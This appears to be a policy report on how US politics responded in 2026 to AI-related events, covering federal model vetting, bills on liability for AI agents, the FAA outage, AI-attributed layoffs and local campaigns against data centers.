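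On June 2, before the break-in, Trump had signed an order under which the government may vet advanced models for national security risks before their release. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the review lasts up to a month (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Less than two weeks before signing, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological edge (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The details of the vetting were still secret in September, when a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

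The leading House bill has a similar history. By early June, legislators were already circulating the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, which dealt with "catastrophic risks". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act's introduction to June. Other accounts date it to July, but even if they are right, its sponsors almost certainly did most of the drafting before OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July.

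Reuters reported on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which suggests it was not a response to it.

Bills about AI agents are more closely connected to the incidents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed one that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed another. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about organizations that use agents, and would direct a federal standards agency to write guidance for them.

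| Response | Date in 2026 | Under way before the break-in became public? | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal vetting before release | June 2 | Yes | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced June or July | Yes, at least in draft | Binding, if it passes |
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September | No | Voluntary |
| Senate inquiry and hearing | September 9 and 30 | No | Demands for answers, no new duties |
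| White House accord | September 29 | Partly, since the June order was also voluntary | Voluntary |
| Lawsuit over the break-in | September 29 | No | An injunction against OpenAI, if it succeeds |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed September 30 | Yes, according to Axios | Depends on existing law |
| Bills on liability for AI agents | Proposed by mid-November | Probably not | Liability for damage, if one passes |

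The incidents probably caused the pauses, the hearing and the liability bills. Trahan's bill, the proposal that would do most to regulate frontier developers, was already under way. The break-ins may still have helped it, since Lau and colleagues report that her reworked version would expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose more about using AI to build new models. But she revised the bill after her party won an election, which gave her a separate reason to ask for more.

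Public support for restraint was broad. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nearly eight in ten favored slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better. The poll came after the break-ins, but without a matching poll from the spring we can't say how much they changed opinion. The poll also doesn't measure how important the issue is to voters, and few voters use Hugging Face.

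Four months is too short to call the warning shots a failure. On December 1, 138 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Trahan was still rewriting the leading House bill. The Senate passed its oil-spill bill within about the same time after the Exxon Valdez accident, but that bill took roughly another year to become law. An AI law on the same schedule would arrive in December 2027. No incident has produced a statute, so Soares's prediction has held so far in that respect, but "approximately nothing" would be too harsh a description of the rest of the response.

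### The November air traffic outage

On November 13, ten days after the midterms, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the United States for four hours, only the second nationwide halt since the September 11 attacks. Airlines canceled more than 16,000 flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to*. It was the most disruptive technical failure of the year, and it had no established connection to AI or to a cyberattack.

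The FAA's nationwide ground stop in November began with a router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas. On October 21, a technician from L3Harris Technologies, a government contractor, tried and failed to install the router as part of a program to modernize air traffic control. He returned on November 13, unaware that the fiber-optic line he was connecting had a fault. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that he forced the change through, which flooded the network with signals and shut it down. L3Harris gives a somewhat different account, in which two types of router were incompatible and a recent line upgrade made the problem worse. The FAA's findings are still preliminary, but neither account mentions an attack or an AI system (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*).

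Officials were less certain in the first days. On November 14, FAA head Bryan Bedford said he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (The Tribune, *Don't believe so*). A day later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still hadn't completely ruled out a cyberattack, and the FBI was assisting the investigation (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*). On November 18, officials including the FBI's deputy director told Congress they had found no sign of a coordinated attack (Al-Aqidi, *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*). The previous nationwide halt, in 2023, had also raised fears of a cyberattack until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

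Many people connected the air traffic outage with other failures that month at Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA). Organizations confirmed nine of the 13 faults listed in IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*, and none blamed hackers. False warnings of a national blackout spread online, and shoppers at Costco stocked up on water, batteries and non-perishable food. In a YouGov poll of November 20–23, two-thirds of Americans thought major outages were happening more often than usual, and 65% were worried about major cyberattacks (*Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026)). Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% thought the failures were no coincidence.

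Officials still raised AI as a possible cause of the outages. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who may chair the intelligence committee in the new Congress, said the outages appeared to result from how quickly AI was changing cybersecurity. He said AI tools find so many weaknesses that organizations have to patch their systems all at once, and older systems can't cope. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who was 98% certain that hackers were not involved, passed on a similar idea from an unnamed contact in the technology industry. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 responded that nothing in the public record pointed to rushed security updates.

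Warner's explanation doesn't fit the air traffic outage well, because the contractor was replacing old communications equipment and had first tried in October. It could fit the NSA's failure, which followed a software patch, but nobody has shown that the agency rushed the patch. Warner had published a plan for AI legislation in July, so he had a proposal ready when the outages made people look for a cause. That makes him a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense and is a reason to treat his explanation with some caution.

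Duffy, the other entrepreneur, proposed fixing the system that had failed. He called the outage a sign that Congress should "lean in" and pay for modernization. Within days, the administration raised its request for air traffic control from $30 billion to about $50 billion. Members of both parties asked for a detailed breakdown, and Representative Rick Larsen, who is in line to chair the House transportation committee, doubted that the agency could spend so much. The stranded passengers were visible victims, but the debate they prompted was about routers, contractors and aviation budgets.

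If an AI system had caused the same failure, officials would probably have been just as unsure of the cause in the early days, and rumors would still have spread faster than evidence. A new cross-party group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, wants to shorten that period. Lau and colleagues write that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus's members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess the cause and advise Congress. A caucus has no power to demand documents, so after an incident like the one at Hugging Face it would depend largely on what the developer chose to tell it.

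## Job losses as a trigger

A wave of layoffs would reach far more voters than a break-in at Hugging Face, and they would understand it without a technical explanation. But several steps lie between layoffs and a law on frontier AI. Companies have to cut jobs or stop hiring on a scale that people notice. People have to blame AI, when they could also blame interest rates, immigrants or remote work, and they have to want more from government than money for those who lost out. Legislators then have to write that demand into a statute, and most labor law applies to employers, which are rarely the companies that train the models.

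### What has happened to jobs

By mid-2026, AI had not visibly reduced overall American employment. The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through records from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is now 19% lower than in the other three, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

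The employment gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and much less because they dismissed them. It appears in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it as an aid.

The researchers call these patterns descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

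Remote work is the main rival explanation for the falling junior share of new hires. According to Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do, such as software development, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore attribute to AI the effects of remote work, which makes junior staff harder to supervise and train. The paper uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the two were estimated together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero.

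Timing is also in dispute. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Lambert and Schindler report that the junior share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by then young workers in AI-exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other workers, so the later decline is new. The gap they measure also remains after controlling for remote work, and it kept widening in 2026, years after the shift to remote work. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they don't rule out large effects from AI.

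Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that this year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when graduates' unemployment usually peaks. They found no spike compared with the previous four summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, which suggests general weakness in the labor market.

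These results don't have to conflict. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a shop counts as employed, but not as a programmer. Census Bureau researchers Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) found signs of this in *Graduating Into Disruption*, which measured each college major's AI exposure by the jobs its graduates had typically taken. According to the Bureau's summary, initial employment fell five points and earnings fell 13% for the most exposed graduates, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In *You’re (not) Hired*, Tucker used employers' administrative records and found that early-career employment in the most exposed industries and states fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

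AI may well be hurting one group of young workers, though economists disagree about how much. Politically, that harm is easy to miss. Companies don't announce the jobs they leave unfilled, and the applicants who would have been hired never learn that those jobs existed. Many of those affected are also in their early twenties, when Americans vote least.

### Whom people blame

Layoffs are more visible than unfilled posts. The usual source for layoff figures is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the cuts employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts November's cuts at 75,321, up 71% from October. According to the German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), employers attributed 28% of the November cuts to AI, and have attributed 142,393 cuts to it since January, about a fifth of the year's total.

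The monthly figures swing widely. Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 7% of cuts in January and nearly 40% in May, and for 87,714 cuts from January through May. Subtracting those cuts and November's 20,992 from the total leaves about 6,700 a month from June to October. During that period, The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reported that market conditions had overtaken AI as the year's leading reason. Cuts attributed to AI rose again in November, from a different mix of companies. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, saying that employers citing AI were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". But total announced cuts for the first 11 months were 41%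 lower than a year earlier.

Employers that blame layoffs on AI may not be giving the true reason. The researcher Fabian Stephany told Outlook Business that "we can use AI to make good excuses," and investors sometimes reward companies for citing AI. In CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), Challenger said that even where AI hasn't replaced the worker, the money for the job is going to AI. Companies may be less forthcoming with the state. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing official layoff notices to tick a box if automation contributed, and according to press reports in early 2026, none had done so.

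What people believe about the cause of job losses matters more politically than what economists can prove, and many already blame AI. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) interviewed Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications without an offer. She thought AI might be part of the reason, though she has no way to check. The article also cites a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

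Americans worry more about AI's effect on jobs nationwide than about their own jobs. WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* cites a Pew finding that 71% expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A Fox News poll in SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* found that 59% of registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years, but 69% of employed voters weren't worried about their own. Still, a record 27% of workers feared for their own jobs in Gallup's August survey, about double the 13% in 2017. Saad found this fear much more common among workers under 45 (34%) than among older workers (19%), who vote more reliably.

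People can also blame the wrong cause for job losses. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu used a national survey of the 2016 election and found that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose trade agreements and favor less immigration. Politicians regularly talked about Mexico and China, while there was no obvious person or country to blame for automation. AI has more recognizable owners than factory robots do, so workers are probably less likely to make this mistake now.

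### What people then ask for

Most of Blue Rose's respondents wanted help for displaced workers and wanted AI companies to pay for lost jobs. Gizmodo reports that nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. Respondents also gave a net trust rating of −41 to the claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses. These views give a strong opening to a candidate with a plan, though the plan could take almost any form.

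Studies suggest that earlier automation moved votes, though seldom toward regulating the machines. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labor markets by how exposed their industries were to industrial robots. More exposed areas swung further toward Donald Trump in 2016, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. The paper's estimates imply that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot exposure hadn't grown in the years before the election. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, about 78,000 votes in all, so almost any factor that moved a small share of votes could have decided the result.

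Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) measured the exposure of individuals, rather than regions, to automation in 13 European countries between 1999 and 2015. Automation may already have pushed a person into a worse job, so instead of using her current job, they estimated which jobs someone of her age, sex and education would have held before robots were adopted, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly her country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties. These parties mostly campaigned on immigration and national sovereignty, so automation often led people to vote for policies that did not address it.

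Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) tested whether learning about the threat of automation changes workers' policy views. In three survey experiments, American workers read about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer concluded in a 2022 review that routine workers had lost most from new technology and disproportionately supported populist parties. They also found that digital technology had created a large group of winners who were content with the status quo. They thought researchers understood much less about how a threat at work leads people to demand a particular policy.

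Newer experiments test reactions to AI itself. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Zhang gave about 2,400 American adults forecasts that AI would transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made readers somewhat more worried about job losses but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. In a 2026 PNAS article, Armin Granulo and colleagues found that presenting AI as a replacement for workers lowered people's trust in democracy and their willingness to take part in political debate about the technology, effects that are unlikely to help a campaign for a statute.

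These experiments are limited evidence of how people would respond to losing their jobs, because participants only read a paragraph. Someone who has been out of work for a year may want things she would never have asked for in a survey. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to warnings, which are what campaigners must rely on until the losses come.

The policies people want after layoffs also depend on what they think caused them. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) had Americans read a fictional news story about a factory laying off its workers, and varied the reason. When production moved abroad, many more respondents wanted limits on imports. Bad management was the only cause that increased support for compensating the workers. Voters may blame employers if they come to see AI layoffs as executives' choices, and would more naturally blame AI developers if they saw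 the layoffs as the result of a dangerous technology.

### The comparison with Chinese imports

The last shock of this kind in the United States was the surge of Chinese imports after President Clinton signed a law normalizing trade with China in October 2000. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or 170,000 to 200,000 a year. The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 are running at a similar rate, about 155,000 a year, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an estimate of net losses, including those at suppliers and local shops, while the second is a count of announced cuts that doesn't subtract any jobs AI creates. The losses from Chinese imports also went on for more than a decade and fell hardest on factory towns, where a closure could ruin a whole district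 and its representative heard about it constantly.

Even so, Congress responded slowly, and mostly with money. In 2002 it expanded Trade Adjustment Assistance, which pays for retraining and income support for people who lose their jobs to imports, but the program reached few of them. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that for each $1,000 of additional imports per worker, government transfers in an area rose by about $58 per person, of which the program supplied less than a dollar. Most of the rest came from general benefits such as disability, pensions and medical care. Congress let the program's authority to accept new workers lapse in 2022.

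Action against the imports themselves took much longer. In 2010 the House voted 348 to 79 for a bill to punish China for holding down its currency, and the Senate passed its own version in 2011, but neither became law. President Trump imposed broad tariffs in July 2018, almost 18 years after the trade law, using powers that Congress had granted in 1974.

The import case suggests that an economic shock can reshape elections long before it leads to a law aimed at its cause. Politicians also found it easier to blame Beijing than to restrain the American retailers that were buying the goods. The leading AI developers are American too, and the Trump administration regards their success as a national interest.

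### What job-loss laws look like

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 already requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Congress passed it after a decade of plant closings. In November 2025 Senators Hawley and Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many people they had dismissed, hired or decided not to hire because of AI. Better numbers could settle some of the disputes over whether AI caused job losses, and so help a later, stronger law. But employers would decide for themselves whether AI was the reason, as they do on New York's form.

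Another kind of law regulates how employers use AI on their staff. California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline a worker. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad, and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a similar bill, SB 947, the next year. Such a ban protects workers from unfair decisions by software, but a human manager could still replace them with AI. The EU's AI Act similarly classes software that helps decide on hiring and dismissal as high-risk, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

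Retraining is the most popular remedy among legislators. Crowell & Moring describe Warner's proposed National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff. The money would come from revenue linked to the depreciation of data center equipment. The Republican senator Mike Rounds, with Warner's support, introduced a bill to create an Economy of the Future Commission, which would advise Congress on how to help workers. Commissions can prepare a law for the next policy window, but they also allow legislators to put off acting.

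A tax would affect AI developers more directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that the government could take a small percentage of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. This would fit what Blue Rose's respondents said they wanted, and it would also raise the price of AI a little.

| Measure | Status | Who would have duties | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
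| Layoff notice act of 1988 | In force | Employers with 100 or more workers | Same as for any employer |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Proposed in 2025 | Large companies and federal agencies | Same as for any employer |
| California ban on AI-only firing | First bill vetoed in 2025, successor introduced in 2026 | Employers | Same as for any employer |
| National Workforce Transition Fund | Proposed in 2026 | Owners of AI data centers, through the tax system | Financial, if they own data centers |
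| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Proposed by November 2026 | The commission | None |
| Tax on AI revenue | Suggested in 2025 | AI companies | Financial |

None of these measures would put a safety duty on developers, and the safety statutes do not address job losses. A model that put a million people out of work without hurting anyone would not count as a catastrophic risk under New York or Illinois law.

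The exception would be a bill that limits the technology itself. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Sanders has campaigned on AI's threat to jobs for at least a year, and labor unions could rally their members to such a cause. Through a bill like this, fear of job losses could lead directly to limits on frontier developers, though the bill is far more ambitious than anything that has passed.

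### Would a white-collar shock be different?

Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a labor force of about 170 million, even a rise from 4.1% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, around 70 times the number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI this year.

A shock to office jobs would be more politically powerful than the loss of factory jobs, partly because office workers vote and donate at higher rates and live in every large city. Political writers and legislators' staff would be at risk themselves or have children who were. There would be fewer and fewer of Gallego and Kurer's winners, who supported the status quo because technology had been good to them. If the change took two years instead of twelve, voters would also have less time to adjust or find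 another explanation. The share of college graduates who fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete has already tripled in five years, from 8% in 2021 to 25%.

Congress can move fast when unemployment jumps. In March 2020, as Covid closed businesses, it passed a relief act of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. The Senate vote was 96 to 0. The act consisted almost entirely of money for households, the unemployed and employers who kept their staff. It regulated no industry, so none had a reason to fight it. A sudden loss of office jobs would probably produce a similar law first, and that relief might calm voters who would otherwise press for limits on AI.

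The 2008 financial crisis is the better precedent for reformers. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and in July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put new duties on the banks that most people blamed. Congress had passed a stimulus law 17 months earlier, so relief didn't prevent regulation. But the banks had caused the crisis by lending and trading recklessly, and regulators could forbid much of that. An AI developer whose product replaces accountants has done what it promised its customers. A law to prevent such job losses would have to limit what models may do or who may use them, which would set lawmakers against both the developers and the businesses saving money with AI.

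In a crisis over jobs, advocates of safety rules could also attach testing and reporting requirements to a relief bill that Congress badly wanted to pass, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs attach their proposals to pressing problems. Developers might accept those terms to avoid a tax or a cap on deployment. The safety text would have to be ready, and its supporters would need enough votes to keep it in the bill once Congress had agreed on the unemployment checks.

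## Local opposition to data centers

Frontier developers train and run their models in the largest data centers. Google's planned site in Hermantown, Minnesota, would need about 500 megawatts, roughly what all the homes in Minneapolis, St. Paul, Duluth and Rochester use together. By late 2026, communities across the United States were fighting such projects, and their opposition had led to dozens of local laws, nearly all of which deal with land, water and electricity.

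### Why a building mobilizes people

Someone who objects to a data center can go to a council meeting, but there is no obvious place to take a complaint about AI models. According to Brookings, technology companies have the power to decide when they release AI, but they need local permits to build data centers.

In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. The national price of a kilowatt-hour has risen more than 6% in a year and 39% in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Those figures reflect every cause of higher prices, so they don't measure how much data centers added, but people whose bills rise while a data center is built nearby will probably connect the two. Neighbors also expect noise, pressure on wells and the loss of farmland.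 Many resent tax breaks for facilities that employ few people once built. In Texas, those tax breaks cost more than $1 billion a year.

In Olson's terms, the neighbors are themselves a concentrated interest, because each has a home or a farm at stake and can see who turns up at meetings.

Opposition also crosses party lines. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers working with environmental groups to protect water. Construction unions support the projects, and their members often defend them at public meetings.

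### Festus, Missouri

The developer CRG wanted to build a $6 billion data center on 360 acres in Festus, a town of about 12,000 people half an hour south of St. Louis. City officials were texting one another about the plan months before its details became public. KBIA's *Data center opposition group sues Festus and proposed developer* (2026) quotes a message of October 1, 2025, in which an official checked that the annexation of the land needed no public hearing and added that passing drivers might mistake the notice for a construction sign.

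Erica Carter, who lives a few minutes' drive from the site, went to her first meeting about the project that November. She had never heard of a data center. When a neighbor asked for volunteers to run petitions and talk to reporters, she thought, "Oh, gross. This is not for me," according to KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). She changed her mind after the chief executive of CRG's parent company presented the project. By May she was leading a petition drive.

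On March 30, 2026, hundreds of residents of a Missouri town asked their city council to reject a proposed data center, but the council approved it by 6 to 2. Eight days later, voters removed all four council members who were up for reelection, and turnout reportedly more than doubled. Rick Belleville, who won one of the seats by more than 40 points, blamed "the way the deal was handled" (Black Enterprise's *Missouri Town Fires City Council Members*). A fifth member resigned the following week.

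The project went ahead anyway. A residents' group, Wake Up JeffCo, sued to reverse the rezoning and the city's contract with CRG. Residents also petitioned to recall the mayor and three remaining council members, and the county clerk said they had collected well over the required number of signatures (KCUR, *Data center opponents in a Missouri town file to recall mayor*, 2026). The officials' lawyer argued that disagreeing with a decision is not grounds for a recall. On June 8 the council voted 4 to 3 against holding the recall elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). A judge dismissed a lawsuit over the recalls on August 31 (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*).

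In late June, CRG presented a design smaller than the city's ordinance allowed, with wider setbacks and a closed-loop cooling system (CRG, 2026). The council annexed more land for the project in August (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). In October, CRG's president said preliminary work would tentatively start in November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap*). The residents' own lawsuit was still open, and a hearing on December 10 could settle it without a trial (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

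Opponents won the election by a wide margin, but the city had already rezoned the land and signed a contract. Replacing four members also didn't give opponents a reliable majority. AI was barely an issue in the dispute. Before the March vote, residents were still asking which company would operate the data center, so they had no AI developer to blame.

Ottawa, Kansas, ended its contract with a developer interested in a 300-acre site, and a court let residents vote on a ten-year ban on data centers above 25 megawatts (O'Shea Becker, in *Ottawa residents win case against city*). The city had tried to keep the question off the ballot.

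### The size of the movement

Heatmap found an even split in September 2025, but by August 2026, 75% of the public opposed data centers in their own community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some of the increase comes from the question, since people accept many things in general that they don't want nearby. But 64% in the Reuters/Ipsos survey also opposed building data centers rapidly anywhere, so opinion has also shifted. Only 14% said they would be willing to live close to one.

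Counts of what the opposition has achieved come from three main sources. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) gives figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The other two are Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

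| Period | What happened | Count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Local opposition blocked or delayed projects | 6 blocked, 10 delayed, worth $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | The same | 8 blocked, 9 delayed, worth $98 billion |
| Up to November 2026 | Local governments enacted bans | More than 300, which delayed 3 projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts |
| November 3, 2026 | Voters decided local measures in 10 states | 40 of 41 results favored new limits or requirements |

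The dollar totals overstate the effect because they combine cancellations with delays. A $17 billion project near Atlanta, which the county had put on hold for 180 days, accounts for about a sixth of the second total. Construction was also booming, so there were more projects to oppose.

The 2.3 gigawatts equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware expects to come online by 2027. The 2.3 gigawatt figure may leave out much of the effect of local opposition, because it covers only delays caused by bans. A ban can also stop a developer from proposing a project, which no tracker would record.

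Trackers also disagree about the November ballot. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that counted 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. They all agree that the industry lost almost everywhere. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings before large industrial projects are approved (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

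The measures varied widely in strength. At least six places banned data centers outright, and in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard more than three-quarters of voters supported the ban. Many others capped a site's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, which allows a conventional data center but not a hyperscale one. Some only paused approvals for 180 days.

More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, an advocacy group, claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an obvious interest in a high figure, but the results are a strong example of voters defeating a well-funded industry on an issue that had its own ballot question.

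A local limit does not always stop a project. State laws often protect developers who already have their approvals. In Missouri, one court blocked Benton County's moratorium in October, but another refused in November to suspend Springfield's while a developer's lawsuit continues (KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026)). In St. Louis, a judge struck down the city's requirement that a $3.1 billion data center supply some of its own renewable power, because the board that imposed it had no authority to make policy (KBIA's *Judge throws out some renewable energy requirements* (2026)).

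### New York, Texas and Congress

In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, for one year. In September Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once promoted the state as a center of AI development, told regulators to halt environmental permits and other approvals for data centers until an audit had assessed their effect on the power grid (CBS News' *Westlake approves agreement, clearing way for controversial North Texas data center*). He also wanted to end the state's tax break. Texas has more data centers under construction than any other state, so a long pause there would matter more than most local bans. But the reason for the pause would disappear if the audit found that the state can supply enough power, or if developers brought their own generators.

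Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act within a month of the midterms. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to take up the bill (WOKV's *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections*). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor (Townhall's *Huge Legacy Piece for Trump* (2026)). The bill then went to President Trump, who had urged Congress to pass it.

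One provision of the bill directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to make data centers pay their share of the existing grid's costs and the extra costs they cause. According to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, the bill also sets deadlines for environmental reviews, gives opponents 150 days to bring certain lawsuits against federal approvals, and makes it harder for agencies to revoke permits.

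Leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, said the bill contained "the toughest restrictions on data centers". Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, a Democrat who opposed it, thought it would bring "a flood of natural gas for data centers". Both descriptions are fair, because the bill charges data center operators more, in response to public anger about electricity bills, but also makes their power plants easier to build.

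Local anger probably explains the provision on costs better than it explains the whole bill. Four senators had negotiated the bill weeks before the election, and oil, gas and clean energy companies wanted it for their own reasons. Still, the bill was ready and addressed a public complaint, and Congress passed it quickly. It does not require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

### Would the pressure reach AI models?

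Local campaigns have trained people who had never been politically active, as Carter's case shows. The Washington Examiner opinion column *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups with more than 525,000 members. Campaigners for safety rules could try to recruit these members, but most joined for other reasons. In the August survey, 13% of opponents voiced a broad distrust of AI. If the same share holds among the 71% of Americans who told Gallup they oppose AI data centers in their area, about 9% of adults object to a local data center partly because of AI. This estimate is rough because it combines two different polls, and people who give one reason in a survey may hold others. Still, that is a large group for an issue that few people name as their top concern.

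Local opposition to data centers also worries politicians. Republican strategists privately warned AI companies that losing Ohio's Senate race could weaken support for data centers nationwide (Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*), and the Republican candidate lost. Legislators who have seen voters punish colleagues for their ties to technology companies may be more willing to vote for an AI safety bill. But they can also show independence from those companies by voting on electricity costs, which their constituents understand better.

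The third possibility is a shortage of computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest projects face delays caused partly by local opposition. Some of those sites would fit under the common 25-megawatt cap. A severe shortage could give developers a reason to bargain, and Congress could then offer them a federal right to build in exchange for binding duties on their models. So far, though, the companies have offered money. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have signed a White House pledge to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their data centers need.

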